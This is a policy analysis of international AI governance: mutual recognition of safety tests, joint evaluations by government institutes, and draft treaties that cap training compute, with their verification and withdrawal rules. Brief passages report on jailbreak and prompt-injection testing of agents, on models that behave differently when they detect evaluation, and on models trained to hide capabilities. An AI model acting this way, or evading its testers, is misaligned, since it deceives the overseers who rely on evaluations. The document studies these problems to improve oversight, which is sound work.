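Trade officials negotiated the agreement, but regulators had to carry it out. The head of the FDA would have to answer to Congress if a drug from a badly inspected factory killed people, and would get little credit for cheaper exports. The agency therefore had good reason to keep doing its own checks. The telecommunications regulator faced a smaller risk, since a mistake could mean a faulty telephone rather than deaths.

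The annex on drug factories gave the FDA three years to assess the European inspectorates, but that period ended without a working arrangement. By the 2010s many medicines for both markets came from factories in India and China, more than either side could easily inspect. Congress gave the FDA clearer power in 2012 to rely on foreign inspections, and FDA staff began to observe European audits. Under the revised annex of 2017, the FDA assessed each country's inspectorate separately. It recognised eight at first and had recognised all 28 by July 2019. Either side can still send its own inspectors.

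AI testing is closer to inspecting drug factories than to testing telephones, because the methods are unsettled and a mistake could do serious harm. But AI institutes may also come to have more to inspect than any one of them can manage, which is the reason the FDA cooperated. They could begin, as the FDA eventually did, by watching each other work and recognising one institute at a time. The revised annex came nineteen years after the original agreement, so a general AI agreement is unlikely to work as soon as ministers sign it.

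### What the EU AI Act offers foreign testers

The EU's AI Act already lets some organisations from outside the EU check whether products meet its requirements. Under *Article 39* (European Commission), these "conformity assessment bodies" may do the work of a "notified body", an assessor that a member state has officially designated, if the EU has concluded an agreement with their country. They must also meet the requirements for European assessors or ensure an equivalent level of compliance.

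A Canadian laboratory therefore can't qualify, however skilled it is, unless Canada has a suitable agreement with the EU. The European Commission's *Recital 127*, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, calls on the Commission to pursue mutual recognition agreements with other countries, and links this to the EU's commitments under the WTO's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade.

The rule covers high-risk AI systems, which the Act defines mostly by their use, for example in hiring or medical devices. A conformity assessment shows whether a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements, according to the definition quoted on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 39*. Foreign assessors have limited work even among these systems, because the provider may assess its own system for most of the listed uses, including hiring. Outside assessors matter mainly for some biometric systems and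 for products that already needed an outside certificate.

The Act covers general-purpose models in a separate chapter, which has no comparable route. Developers of the most capable models must evaluate them and reduce serious risks, under the supervision of the EU's AI Office. No notified body has to approve the model before sale, so Article 39 gives foreign testers no role. A Canadian laboratory could one day certify medical software built on GPT-6 Astra for the European market, but not the model itself.

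Foreign testers can still take part less formally. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reports that the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models requires its signatories to give qualified independent evaluators adequate access, information and time. A foreign institute might be one of those evaluators, and the AI Office could read its report, but Article 39 does not oblige the office to accept the findings in place of its own.

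American state law may also provide evidence. From January 2028, Illinois will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission independent compliance audits and publish summaries. European officials could use these audits to see whether a company follows its legal duties, but they would learn less about what a particular model can do. The summaries would also leave out much of what a tester would want to know.

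### Joint tests by the safety institutes

Government institutes have tried out parts of mutual recognition by testing models together. Their group, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, was called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes until late 2025. Its members come from Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. The United Kingdom became its coordinator around the time of the name change, according to Digital Watch's *Global network strengthens AI measurement and evaluation*. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) found three published joint exercises, the latest from July 2025.

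In the first, a pilot in late 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes ran Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on three public benchmarks, including school mathematics and reading comprehension. According to the US standards agency, NIST, the teams knew that some of these tests were probably too easy for current models. They wanted to learn how to run a test jointly, and recorded choices such as how much randomness to allow in the model's answers. TechRepublic's *UK, US, EU Authorities Gather in San Francisco to Discuss AI Safety* reports that the main lesson was that small differences in method can affect the results.

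The second exercise, published in February 2025, tested whether safeguards hold in different languages. The institutes gave two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, the same kinds of prompts in ten languages (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026, *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*). The prompts covered privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property and attempts to get round the safeguards. Native speakers judged whether each answer was acceptable, and the institutes compared their judgements with those of a third AI model.

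On average, 85.1% of one model's answers were acceptable and 73.7% of the other's. Safeguards in most other languages were slightly weaker than in English, and resistance to jailbreaks was the weakest area. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one model handled only about half of the jailbreak attempts acceptably. But privacy results were worse in English than in the other languages, so an English test doesn't reliably show a model's best performance. Vij and colleagues call the findings indicative because they rest mostly on single runs and few human judges.

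The AI judge made a typical mistake when someone asked whether they could run a DNA test on a lock of a named man's hair. The model gave practical advice with some legal cautions. The AI judge accepted the answer because it contained a warning, while the human judge rejected it because the advice helped with an invasion of privacy. In Japanese, the AI and human judges disagreed on 18.9% of answers. If Japan required 85% of answers to be acceptable, a model that the AI judge scored at 90% might still fail human review.

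The third exercise, in July 2025, focused on agents. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the exercise, in which Singapore led tests on fraud and leaks of sensitive information and Britain led tests on cybersecurity. Singapore's part used 158 tasks, half of them on fraud, in nine languages. Some were direct requests to do harm. In others, a file that the agent had to read contained a hidden malicious instruction, or an innocent job contained a trap, such as a password in a list of tweets to post.

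An agent passed the tweet task if it left the password out, but failed if it refused the task altogether. This is a sensible way to score safety, because a model that refuses everything does no harm but is no use to anyone. The tools were simulated, which prevented real damage but made the tests less realistic. As in the second exercise, Seah and colleagues aimed more to improve the methods than to rank the models. Adan and colleagues report that automated judging was least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili.

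#### Who ran the models

Adan and colleagues also looked at what each institute did. The institutes that led the exercises ran the models and built the tools for scoring them. France, South Korea and the EU's AI Office ran their own tests in the third exercise. Kenya wrote ten fraud tasks and the tools for them, but according to the published reports, Singapore ran those tasks. Neither Kenya nor Canada has a documented role in running models in any of the three exercises, so national income doesn't fully explain how the work was divided.

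This division matters more to mutual recognition than credit in the report does. If Kenya can't run a model, it can't repeat a test it doubts. It could accept Singapore's results, but Singapore would have no Kenyan results to accept in return. Adan and colleagues recommend that participants get direct access to models, lead at least one part of an exercise and be free to publish. The documents don't show whether Kenya and Canada wanted a larger role.

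### Why a test result may not transfer

A foreign safety report can be honest and competent but describe a different product from the one now on offer. When Anthropic restored Fable 5 in July 2026, it added a classifier that blocked the jailbreak Amazon had found, so an earlier test of the safeguards would have been out of date. Developers also change models without such publicity, so a certificate should apply to a named version and lapse after any change that could affect its conclusions.

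Even the same version of a model can perform differently from one supplier to another. The network's first shared guidance, NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), completed in July 2026, warns that companies may materially change a model's capabilities, for example by compressing it or limiting how much text it can take in. It tells testers to record who served the model, which settings they used and whether the safeguards were on. With those records, Canada would at least know whether a Korean report concerned the model that Canadians can buy.

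The meaning of a test score depends on whether the model's safeguards were on. Suppose a model completes two of ten simulated break-ins with its safeguards on and eight with them off. Canada can use the first score to judge how much help an ordinary user would probably get, and the second to judge what a thief with the weights could do. If Korea reports only one score and doesn't explain how the testers got it, Canadian officials may badly misjudge the risk.

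Differences in law and culture can also make a test invalid in another country. The second joint exercise used prompts about intellectual property, including one about T.S. Eliot's poem *The Waste Land*. Canada's reviewers noted that the poem's copyright had expired under Canadian law at the start of 2016. A model that helped someone copy it would fail a test in a country where the copyright still applied, even though copying it is legal in Canada. Biological and cyber tests have fewer of these problems because a pathogen is equally dangerous everywhere. But a model may still refuse a request in English and comply with it in Kiswahili.

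Testers also get unequal access. One institute may have weeks to test an unreleased model with its safeguards off, while another can test only the public version. If the second finds nothing alarming, that may be because its access was too limited. When Britain's institute lost early access to some American models in September 2026, any country relying on its results would have had to wait too. MINT Research describes a possible remedy from Carly Tryens, who writes for the audit organisation AVERI. Testers could work inside a secure enclave, a protected system that lets them examine a model closely without taking it away. This would help only if developers admitted foreign testers on the same terms as domestic ones.

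Some models behave differently when they detect that they are being tested. The shared guidance asks evaluators to report any sign of this, but notes that a model may recognise a test without revealing it. A second institute that repeated the same questions would get the same misleading result, so members would gain something by using different tests.

The guidance doesn't yet cover tests of safeguards, tests of agents or the interpretation of results, the matters on which mutual recognition would most depend. UK AISI says members will work on further guidance, particularly on agents. They may not agree easily. NIST (2026) said in February that the American institute would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the network as well as for rigorous measurement.

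### Accepting a result without accepting the release

Governments can rely on the same safety test without agreeing on how much risk is acceptable or whether to allow sales. Suppose a laboratory reports that a model completes eight of ten simulated cyberattacks. South Korea might allow sales because its companies want help finding their security weaknesses, while Canada might refuse because many of its hospitals run old software.

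The revised EU-US annex on drug factories distinguishes accepting a foreign inspection from approving a drug for sale. The FDA can accept a French inspector's findings about a factory and still decide for itself whether Americans may buy the drug. In early AI testing, the testers likewise did not decide whether a model was released. According to NIST, the American and British institutes ran separate but complementary tests on OpenAI's o1 model before its release in December 2024 and gave their findings to OpenAI, which decided to release it.

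Companies would gain less from shared test reports that each government reviews separately than from a single approval valid everywhere. If twenty governments share a report but each takes two months to read it, the developer avoids paying for repeated tests but still waits two months. Members could limit the delay by giving each government, for example, ten working days to object with reasons, after which sales could begin. A small state without its own experts could follow another member's decisions and later stop doing so.

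This division of labour works for hosted models because Canada can block a model that South Korea allows. It fails when a developer publishes a model's weights, because once South Korea has approved publication, people in Canada and everywhere else can download a copy whatever their governments decide. An agreement could therefore let each member decide on hosted models but require a joint decision before any member allows a developer to publish the weights of a model that has failed an agreed test for dangerous capabilities.

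## Agreements that limit AI development, and how they end

In the bargains described so far, one state gives access in exchange for another's safety tests. Under an agreement to limit development, each state limits its own development on the condition that the others do the same. For example, state A stops training larger models because its rival, state R, stops too.

A leading country that pauses AI development alone gains little time. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published in November 2025, Aaron Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause might last about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. If China paused too but nobody else did, another country's developers would probably reach the frontier within a couple of years. The draft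 therefore starts with the United States and China but is meant to cover all countries. Scher and colleagues argue that nobody knows how to align a superintelligence with human values, and that even a 10% chance of human extinction would justify a halt, possibly for decades.

### A ban on large training runs

The MIRI draft sets different rules for training runs according to the total number of arithmetic operations they use:

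- Above 10²⁴ operations, no party may train a model or let anyone on its territory do so.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴, the developer must submit its code and data in advance. American and Chinese inspectors must both be at the site and approve the run in writing.
- Below 10²², anyone can train a model without asking.

A stricter limit of 10²³ operations applies to further training of existing models. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ operations and had published the weights of many of them. Governments can't stop people from using the published models, but they might stop people from improving them much.

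The ban would have covered models already on the market, such as V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek trained using about 3 × 10²⁴ operations. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody can reliably predict a model's capabilities before it is trained. They would rather limit capabilities directly, but they use computing power as a substitute because inspectors can measure it.

Other proposals set different thresholds, though mostly to trigger oversight. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) lists suggestions from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations. The EU's AI Act imposes extra duties above 10²⁵.

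A limit on operations also requires a limit on unmonitored chips, because a small number of chips can do a large amount of training if they run for long enough. Under the MIRI draft, anyone with more computing power than 16 H100s would have to keep the chips in a facility that inspectors can visit. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few hobbyists would be affected. On fairly optimistic assumptions, that many chips would take about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴. States would have 120 days to find larger clusters and move them into declared facilities. Companies could still own their chips and use them remotely.

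The United States and China would each have a veto over everyone's medium-sized models. If a Kenyan university wanted to use 10²³ operations to train a model in Kiswahili, either country's inspector could refuse permission. Kenya would have no veto over American or Chinese models. The agreement's technical body could exempt safe uses such as medical technology, but the United States and China could each block the exemption.

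The website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* has another version of the treaty, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*. This draft sets the same limits on training and chips but shares power more widely. Its council has 15 members, including the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, and every party gets a vote at an annual conference. Any party can block an amendment, whereas in the MIRI version the United States and China can amend the treaty for everyone if they both agree. Scher and colleagues prefer a small council because it can adapt the rules quickly. But a state that opted into their version would accept future duties it hadn't seen and couldn't vote on.

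### Chips for members only

Members of the MIRI agreement could normally buy AI chips from each other, as long as the technical body tracked the sale. The technical body would normally refuse sales to non-members. Non-members could still rent chips in member states, because inspectors would monitor how those chips were used. Scher and colleagues say members could end these rentals too.

Chipmaking machines would face tighter rules. Even a sale between members would need American and Chinese consent, because a state could join the agreement, build its own chip factories and then leave. AI chips are typically useful for only a few years, but a factory can keep making new ones for much longer.

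Membership would therefore let a state own large numbers of chips without other members treating them as a threat. This is a stronger incentive than hosted access for a state that wants its own data centres, but the state would have to open them to foreign inspectors.

Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips, but China would object to its signing an agreement as a state. Scher and colleagues point to nuclear inspections as a precedent. Taiwan isn't a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it lets the International Atomic Energy Agency inspect its facilities under an agreement that also includes the United States. Taiwan could accept chip inspections in the same way.

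### A pause that depends on test results

Scholefield and colleagues propose a conditional treaty, under which developers could keep training large models unless tests revealed an unacceptable risk. It would work as follows:

1. Government AI safety institutes set a threshold in training compute and revise it when necessary. Scholefield and colleagues don't suggest a number.
2. The institutes, or other public bodies, test each model above the threshold during its development. They get access to its inner workings, not just its answers. Accredited private auditors can check the developer's security and risk management.
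3. If the institutes decide that a model poses an unacceptable risk, whether from misuse, malfunction or loss of control, the state where it is being developed must make sure that work on it stops.

The treaty would ideally cover military models as well as civilian ones, and both the United States and China would have to join. It would not exempt an international research laboratory, although several other proposals would.

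Compared with the MIRI draft, this would burden developers much less if their models turned out to be safe, but it would depend much more on the testers' judgement. Suppose A's institute finds that A's best model can help a novice make a pathogen, while R's institute clears R's best model. A would have to stop while R could carry on. A's institute and the government that pays its staff would both know this before the institute reported its finding.

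A would therefore want to see how R's institute reached its conclusion. Scholefield and colleagues expect that some institutes will have security clearance to test only their own country's models, so members would have to recognise each other's results. Their proposal leaves open whether one institute's objection is enough to stop a model, and who settles a disagreement between two institutes. A second opinion from a third country's testers would help, if A and R both gave them access.

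The treaty also needs a rule for unclear results. Scholefield and colleagues want the institutes to be convinced that a model is acceptably safe, but they require a pause only if the institutes find that it isn't. The institutes could easily reach neither conclusion. This might happen often, since Britain's institute has said that tests can't yet certify a system as safe. An unclear result would stop the model if developers have to prove safety, but not if the institutes have to prove danger.

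### When to relax the limits

A fixed limit on training would also block models that later research had made safe, so the parties need a way to raise it. Lennart Finke's *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* examines how they might decide when to do so. He found that none of the arms control and environmental treaties he surveyed specified when its purpose would be fulfilled, and that most dealt only with states that wanted to leave early.

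Finke judges possible conditions by four criteria. In order of importance, they are:

- **Accuracy:** whether the condition reflects the real risk, even when companies try to meet it without becoming safer.
- **Sovereignty:** whether a state that changes its mind has a plausible way out.
- **Verifiability:** whether everyone can tell that the condition has been met.
- **Precedent:** whether similar conditions have worked in earlier treaties.

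He rates the options as follows:

| Condition for relaxing or ending the limits | Accuracy | Sovereignty | Verifiability | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
| A fixed end date | Low | Medium | High | High |
| Extraordinary events that let one state withdraw | Low | High | Low | Medium |
| No serious AI incidents | Medium | Medium | High | Low |
| A single global AI project | Medium | Low | High | Low |
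| Progress in safety research and preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Conditions to be agreed later | Not rated | High | Not rated | Medium |

Progress in safety is the most accurate condition because it addresses the reason for the limits, but it is hard to turn into a test. In one study Finke cites, testers spent 3,000 hours trying to make an AI system give harmful answers, and none succeeded on all ten test cases. When the developer opened the challenge to the public, several people did so within five days. An agreement to raise the limit after a system survived 3,000 hours of testing would have raised it too soon.

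Ending the limits after a period without incidents would also be risky, because a company or state that wanted to keep them could cause an incident on purpose. And a year without incidents from today's models would be little evidence that larger ones are safe. If ending the limits depended instead on a global project that a particular state had to join, that state could keep the limits in force by staying out.

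Finke recommends a five-year agreement. During that time, a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limits, covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the parties couldn't agree on the conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. This follows the two-step pattern of the ozone treaties, except that Finke would impose the limits at the start because AI changes so quickly.

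The MIRI draft has no end date. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting the limits only after alignment researchers have built a record of success over several years and experts agree that their methods work. They also mention strong controls on misuse and a globally monitored AI project.

These proposals give power to different states when the parties disagree. Under the MIRI draft, the limits stay unless the United States and China both agree to lift them, so the more cautious of the two decides. Under Finke's plan, the limits end unless the parties agree to keep them, so a state that wants to race can reject every condition and wait. Finke suggests a chosen group of signatories could decide if unanimity seems unlikely. This would stop a small state from ending the agreement, but the United States and China would presumably both insist on joining the group.

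### Withdrawal and notice

Article X of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty lets a party leave if it decides that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty have endangered its supreme interests. It must explain those events to the other parties and the UN Security Council three months in advance (Finke incorrectly gives six). The withdrawing state judges its own reasons, much as France did in its reservation at the International Court of Justice.

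North Korea is the only party to have used the withdrawal clause of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. It gave notice in March 1993 and suspended its withdrawal in June, one day before it would have taken effect. In January 2003 it announced that it was leaving and claimed that only one day of the notice period remained. Many states still don't recognise the withdrawal. North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in 2006, and the Security Council responded with sanctions, which have not made it give up its weapons. An AI agreement should at least require a state that cancels its notice to restart the full notice period if it later decides to leave.

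The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited the number and size of warships, required two years' notice to withdraw. If one power withdrew, the treaty ended for all of them. This rule suits an agreement in which states accept limits because their rivals do, since no state has to keep to the limits after a rival has stopped. But it also lets one state end the limits for everyone. Japan gave notice in 1934, and the treaty ended for every party at the end of 1936.

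Scher and colleagues require 12 months' notice of withdrawal, to protect members from a state that leaves to build a superintelligence. Finke recommends four months, because an outsider might acquire enough chips to catch up with the members, who would then need to be free of the limits before it finished its data centre. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre took around four months. If no outsider could catch up, Finke wouldn't include a withdrawal clause at all.

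#### What a state could train in three or twelve months

The number of operations in a training run is roughly

number of chips × useful operations per second × seconds.

Under Scher and colleagues' assumptions, an H100 performs about 990 trillion useful operations per second, half its maximum speed at low numerical precision.

| H100-equivalents | Operations in 3 months | Operations in 12 months | Time to reach the 10²⁴ limit |
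|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.2 × 10²³ | 5.0 × 10²³ | 2 years |
| 1,000 | 7.8 × 10²⁴ | 3.1 × 10²⁵ | 12 days |
| 10,000 | 7.8 × 10²⁵ | 3.1 × 10²⁶ | 28 hours |
| 100,000 | 7.8 × 10²⁶ | 3.1 × 10²⁷ | 3 hours |

These figures are upper estimates for a single run, since developers lose time to breakdowns and failed experiments. Even so, a state with 100,000 chips could exceed the MIRI limit in an afternoon. In three months, it could perform almost 800 times as many operations as the limit allows.

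A state that has given notice to withdraw is still legally bound by the limit until it leaves. During the notice period it can collect data, hire engineers and write the code, then start the prohibited training on the first day after its exit. Longer notice gives the other members more time to respond, but it doesn't slow the training run itself. If the state ignores the limit as soon as it gives notice, a longer period helps the others only if they act during it.

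What happens to a departing state's chips therefore matters more than how much notice it gives. The MIRI draft requires the state to hand over its large clusters and chipmaking equipment or make them permanently unusable. A state that kept only 16 chips in one cluster couldn't reach the limit within a year. A state that wanted to race would probably refuse to give up its chips, but its refusal would warn the other states.

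The rule is much harder to apply to the founders. If China gave notice, the United States might do the same to avoid being the only one still bound. Each would then have to surrender its chips to a council whose only members were leaving. Scher and colleagues mention stronger options, such as switches that would let each country permanently disable the other's chips, or data centres in third countries that could seize them. These would make withdrawal less dangerous but would also let a hostile government shut down a rival's AI during an unrelated crisis.

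### Would limits freeze the leaders' advantage?

The MIRI draft bans new large models but lets people run existing ones. American and Chinese companies could therefore keep using models that India, for example, would never be allowed to match. Members with fewer chips might think the leaders wrote this rule after they had finished building their own models.

The naval treaty shows how such resentment can end an agreement. It allowed Japan three tons of battleships for every five that Britain and the United States each had. Japan later demanded equality, didn't get it, and left. But the leading powers had also made a visible sacrifice by scrapping dozens of large ships, whereas the MIRI draft doesn't require its leading members to delete their largest models.

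Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the United States would also make a sacrifice by giving up its technological lead. They expect most other states to join once those states understand the danger, and propose offering them security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. If that didn't work, members could use sanctions. The proposal addresses how to get states to join better than it addresses whether the terms are fair.

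The founders could make the terms fairer by guaranteeing all members hosted access to the old models at a fixed price. India could then use the models, but would still depend on foreign suppliers. Letting India train its own equivalent would give it more independence, but would also create another set of weights to steal and another group of engineers who could build something larger.

### How quickly would the limits go out of date?

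Better algorithms let developers train an equally capable model with fewer operations. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number needed has fallen by a factor of three each year. If this continued, then after t years a run at the 10²⁴ limit would produce a model that would take

10²⁴ × 3ᵗ

operations to train today. After three years, that would be 2.7 × 10²⁵, well above the EU's threshold for extra duties.

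To keep models at the same level, the parties would have to lower the limit instead. After five years it would have to be about 4 × 10²¹, below the level at which developers now have to report a run. The limit on unmonitored chips would have to fall from 16 to about five after one year and to less than one after three. Inspectors might then have to monitor ordinary people's computers, which Scher and colleagues consider neither clearly feasible nor morally desirable.

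Their main answer is to restrict research as well. The parties would ban or monitor work on more efficient training methods, better AI chips and new approaches to AI that might need far less computing power. Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is controversial and normally a bad idea, but argue that a limit on computing power would fail without it. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do this research.

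Even a partly successful ban would help. If progress slowed from a factor of 3 a year to 1.5, the limit would have to fall to about 1.3 × 10²³ after five years, which is within the range that inspectors already monitor. But a single discovery could invalidate this calculation. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, was equivalent to around two years of ordinary progress.

The draft also lets the head of the technical body lower the limits immediately in an emergency. The change lapses after 30 days unless the United States and China both approve it. Either country could therefore end the stricter limits by withholding approval, perhaps because its companies had found a way to benefit from the old ones.

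Finke raises the possibility of limiting dangerous capabilities directly, such as an AI's ability to copy itself or carry out cyberattacks without help. Such a limit wouldn't become outdated as algorithms improved. But states would have to agree on how to measure those capabilities, and companies could train models to hide them.

### Is joining optional if members may attack outsiders?

The MIRI draft goes much further than refusing to sell chips to non-members. If a state appears to be building a superintelligence, members may take "Protective Actions" against it, whether or not it has joined. They would normally try sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council first. They could then sabotage its computers, seize its chips or bomb its data centres. Members promise not to retaliate against each other for justified Protective Actions.

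Suppose state C never joins and starts a training run of 10²⁵ operations in its own data centre. The draft presumes that any unauthorised run above the limit is aimed at superintelligence. C could then face military attack for breaking a rule it never accepted.

Scher and colleagues reply that a superintelligence built anywhere would threaten everyone, so states would have a right to defend themselves. They cite Article 51 of the UN Charter, which recognises self-defence after an armed attack, and argue that the speed of the threat may justify acting before an attack. Many governments would dispute that reading, especially if experts disagreed about whether C's model was dangerous. The members' promise not to retaliate wouldn't bind C or its allies outside the agreement.

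To prevent abuse, the draft requires any attack to be necessary and proportionate, and bars members from using one to take territory or change a government. The attacker must publicly explain the attack's purpose and what would end it, and the council reviews the action afterwards. Scher and colleagues argue that stating all this openly deters dangerous projects better than leaving the threat implied.

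The council acts by consensus, so it couldn't use the review to condemn the United States for unjustifiably bombing a data centre unless the United States agreed. In the version on the book's website, a majority of the 15 members would be enough to condemn it.

Refusing to sell chips to C is compatible with an opt-in agreement, because members are only withholding what they own, but destroying chips C already has is coercion, whatever the justification. C could still decide whether to accept inspections and receive the benefits of membership, but it would have no real choice about the ban on large models. Leaving wouldn't restore that choice, because the draft allows the same attacks on former members.

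## Checking compliance and answering a breach

State A can't respond to a breach until it learns of it. State B gains little if it skips its safety tests for a month before A notices, but if it skips them for two years, it may already have what it wanted by the time A cuts off B's access.

### How soon a breach has to come to light

Suppose B gains g in each period in which it cheats unnoticed. After T periods, A finds out and withdraws its benefits, and from then on B is worse off by L per period than if it had complied. Governments usually care more about the near future, so B values something one period away at d times its value today, where d, the discount factor, is between 0 and 1.

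In today's value, B's total gain from cheating is

g + gd + gd² + … + gd^(T−1) = g(1 − d^T)/(1 − d).

Its losses start T periods from now and never end, so they come to d^T × L/(1 − d). B complies if the gain is no larger than the loss. Multiplying both by (1 − d) gives the condition

g(1 − d^T) ≤ d^T × L.

With d = 0.9, g = 2 and L = 1, the two sides are:

| Periods before A responds (T) | Gain from cheating, g(1 − d^T) | Loss afterwards, d^T × L | Does B comply? |
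|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.90 | Yes |
| 2 | 0.38 | 0.81 | Yes |
| 3 | 0.54 | 0.73 | Yes |
| 4 | 0.69 | 0.66 | No |
| 5 | 0.82 | 0.59 | No |

B therefore complies if A responds within three periods and cheats if A needs four. The delay includes the time A spends deciding what to do. If a period is a month and A's inspectors take two months to find the breach, B will cheat if A's ministers need another two to agree on a response.

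A larger penalty gives inspectors more time. With L at 2, B would comply even if A took six periods to respond. Halving B's gain from cheating would have the same effect.

Governments also have to be more patient when inspectors are slow. In the example, d has to be at least 0.67 if A responds after one period, just over 0.90 if it takes four, and 0.97 if it takes twelve. *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026) proves more generally that two agents who sign a contract will both comply if they are patient enough, provided that each is certain to notice a breach and both then stop cooperating for good.

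Inspectors don't have to be certain of catching B. If they have a chance p of finding the breach in each period, then by the same calculation B complies if g is at most d × p × L/(1 − d). With these numbers, p must be at least 22%. Monthly inspections that miss most violations can therefore still deter them, as long as the inspectors keep coming back and B can't predict what they will check.

The tolerable delay also depends on how fast a cheater could catch up. In Gan's example, the follower would need 12 months to catch up at the start of a pause, but 5.74 months after two years. The agreement stops being worthwhile when the leader has less than 6.89 months to respond. If the follower had as much compute as the leader, it would catch up in 4.4 months, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring.

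### What inspectors can check

Newly made chips are the easiest thing to track because so few companies can make them. Koopmanschap and Barten (*How to Catch a GPU*, 2026) think members could use today's methods to follow every new AI chip from the factory to a monitored data centre. If members lost track of the chips, they could halt production.

With the host government's permission, inspectors could also start visiting declared data centres immediately. They would count the chips and install cameras to make sure none were removed, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024). Most of the other methods the paper examines need years of research first.

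Finding out what the chips are doing is harder. One method, compute accounting, works roughly as follows:

1. The developer logs what its chips did and gives inspectors a cryptographic commitment to each record. This is a short code that lets them confirm later that nobody has altered the record.
2. The inspectors pick some records at random and rerun the work in a data centre that both sides trust.
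3. If the results match, they accept the log and add up the chip-hours it doesn't explain. There must be too few of these for a prohibited training run.

To rule out a single large training run, a data centre's owner would have to account for nearly all of its chips' time. On the assumptions used for the MIRI draft's training limits, a run of 10²⁴ operations takes about 280,000 H100-hours. A data centre with 10,000 H100s has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month, so its owner would have to account for over 96% of them. With 100,000 chips, the share rises to 99.6%.

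Belfield describes a simpler check, in which an auditor sends cryptographic challenges to random chips. A chip that answers late may be busy with an undeclared run. The check protects the developer's secrets because it shows only whether a chip is in use, but this also means it can't distinguish training from answering customers. Scher and Thiergart suggest making training impractical instead. Inspectors could divide the chips into groups of, say, 128, with fast connections within each group and very slow connections outside it. A group could still send text answers to users, but it couldn't exchange enough data with other groups to train a large model efficiently.

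Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, estimate which kinds of agreement states could verify at the time of writing and after five years of serious effort:

| Agreement | In 2025 | After five years of serious effort |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing AI chips | Yes, if the supplier can tolerate the risk of misuse | Same |
| Pooling resources for a common goal | Yes | Yes |
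| Detecting and responding to computational emergencies | No | Maybe |
| Regulating what data centres compute | No | Yes |
| Regulating AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

Checking compliance in data centres depends on new equipment. Harack and colleagues think engineers could design monitoring devices and install them in a data centre's network with perhaps several months of focused work. Building new controls into the chips would take several years, and rival governments would struggle to confirm that the chips contained nothing else.

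Koopmanschap and Barten are more optimistic about data centres that members already know about, and *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* likewise calls its controls technically sufficient if states adopted them today. Both rely on inspectors having constant physical access to the chips, and on switching chips off if doubts remain. Koopmanschap and Barten do not consider legal, commercial and sovereignty objections, whereas Harack and colleagues assume that governments will use AI for military and intelligence secrets. The optimistic estimate is a fair guide to what frightened governments could do in an emergency, but Harack and colleagues' estimate is a better guide to what rivals would sign in ordinary times.

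#### Checking a declared safety test

Suppose B says its model passed the agreed tests. A wants to know that B tested the same model it released, but B doesn't want to hand over the weights. A may not want to reveal its test questions either, since B could train the model to pass them, and questions about biological weapons may themselves be dangerous.

*AI Verification* (Harack 2026) describes a possible solution that Anthropic, UK AISI and the nonprofit OpenMined demonstrated. Each party could inspect the test code before it ran on private data from more than one organisation, and none had to reveal its data to the others. Such tests can use confidential computing, a feature of newer AI chips that protects data during a calculation. Harack thinks this protection is probably good enough for commercial models, but wouldn't rely on it to protect state secrets from a determined American or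 Chinese attempt to break in.

Scher and Thiergart point out that the science of testing models is at an early stage, so A might confirm that B ran every test and still learn little about how dangerous the model is.

The wording of a rule affects how much A has to check. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) notes that if a rule only requires B to run certain work, inspectors need only check that B ran it, but a ban requires them to check that B did nothing prohibited, including in places it never declared. "Test these three models" is therefore much easier to verify than "test every frontier model", which also requires A to look for any models B has hidden.

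### What remains hard to see

A large data centre is difficult to miss unless its owner hides it. Koopmanschap and Barten explain that a data centre with about 10,000 H100-equivalents needs big cooling towers or water-cooled chillers, which look odd on such a small building. One with 1,000 can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or supermarket, and one with 100 fits in a 12-metre shipping container. An automated classifier of satellite images found every data centre in its sample above 10 megawatts, roughly the power that 10,000 H100s need, but missed all four smaller ones.

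Koopmanschap and Barten say that the 10,000-chip figure rests on one analysis, and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. But they can't rule out a deliberately hidden site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips. There are enough untraced chips to fill one. Epoch AI linked 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of the rest, leaving about a million untraced.

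Even 1,000 H100s could reach the MIRI draft's training limit in 12 days, so monthly inspections could easily take place after a hidden run had ended. Tracking new chips would become more useful over time, because hidden chips would age and their owner couldn't replace them.

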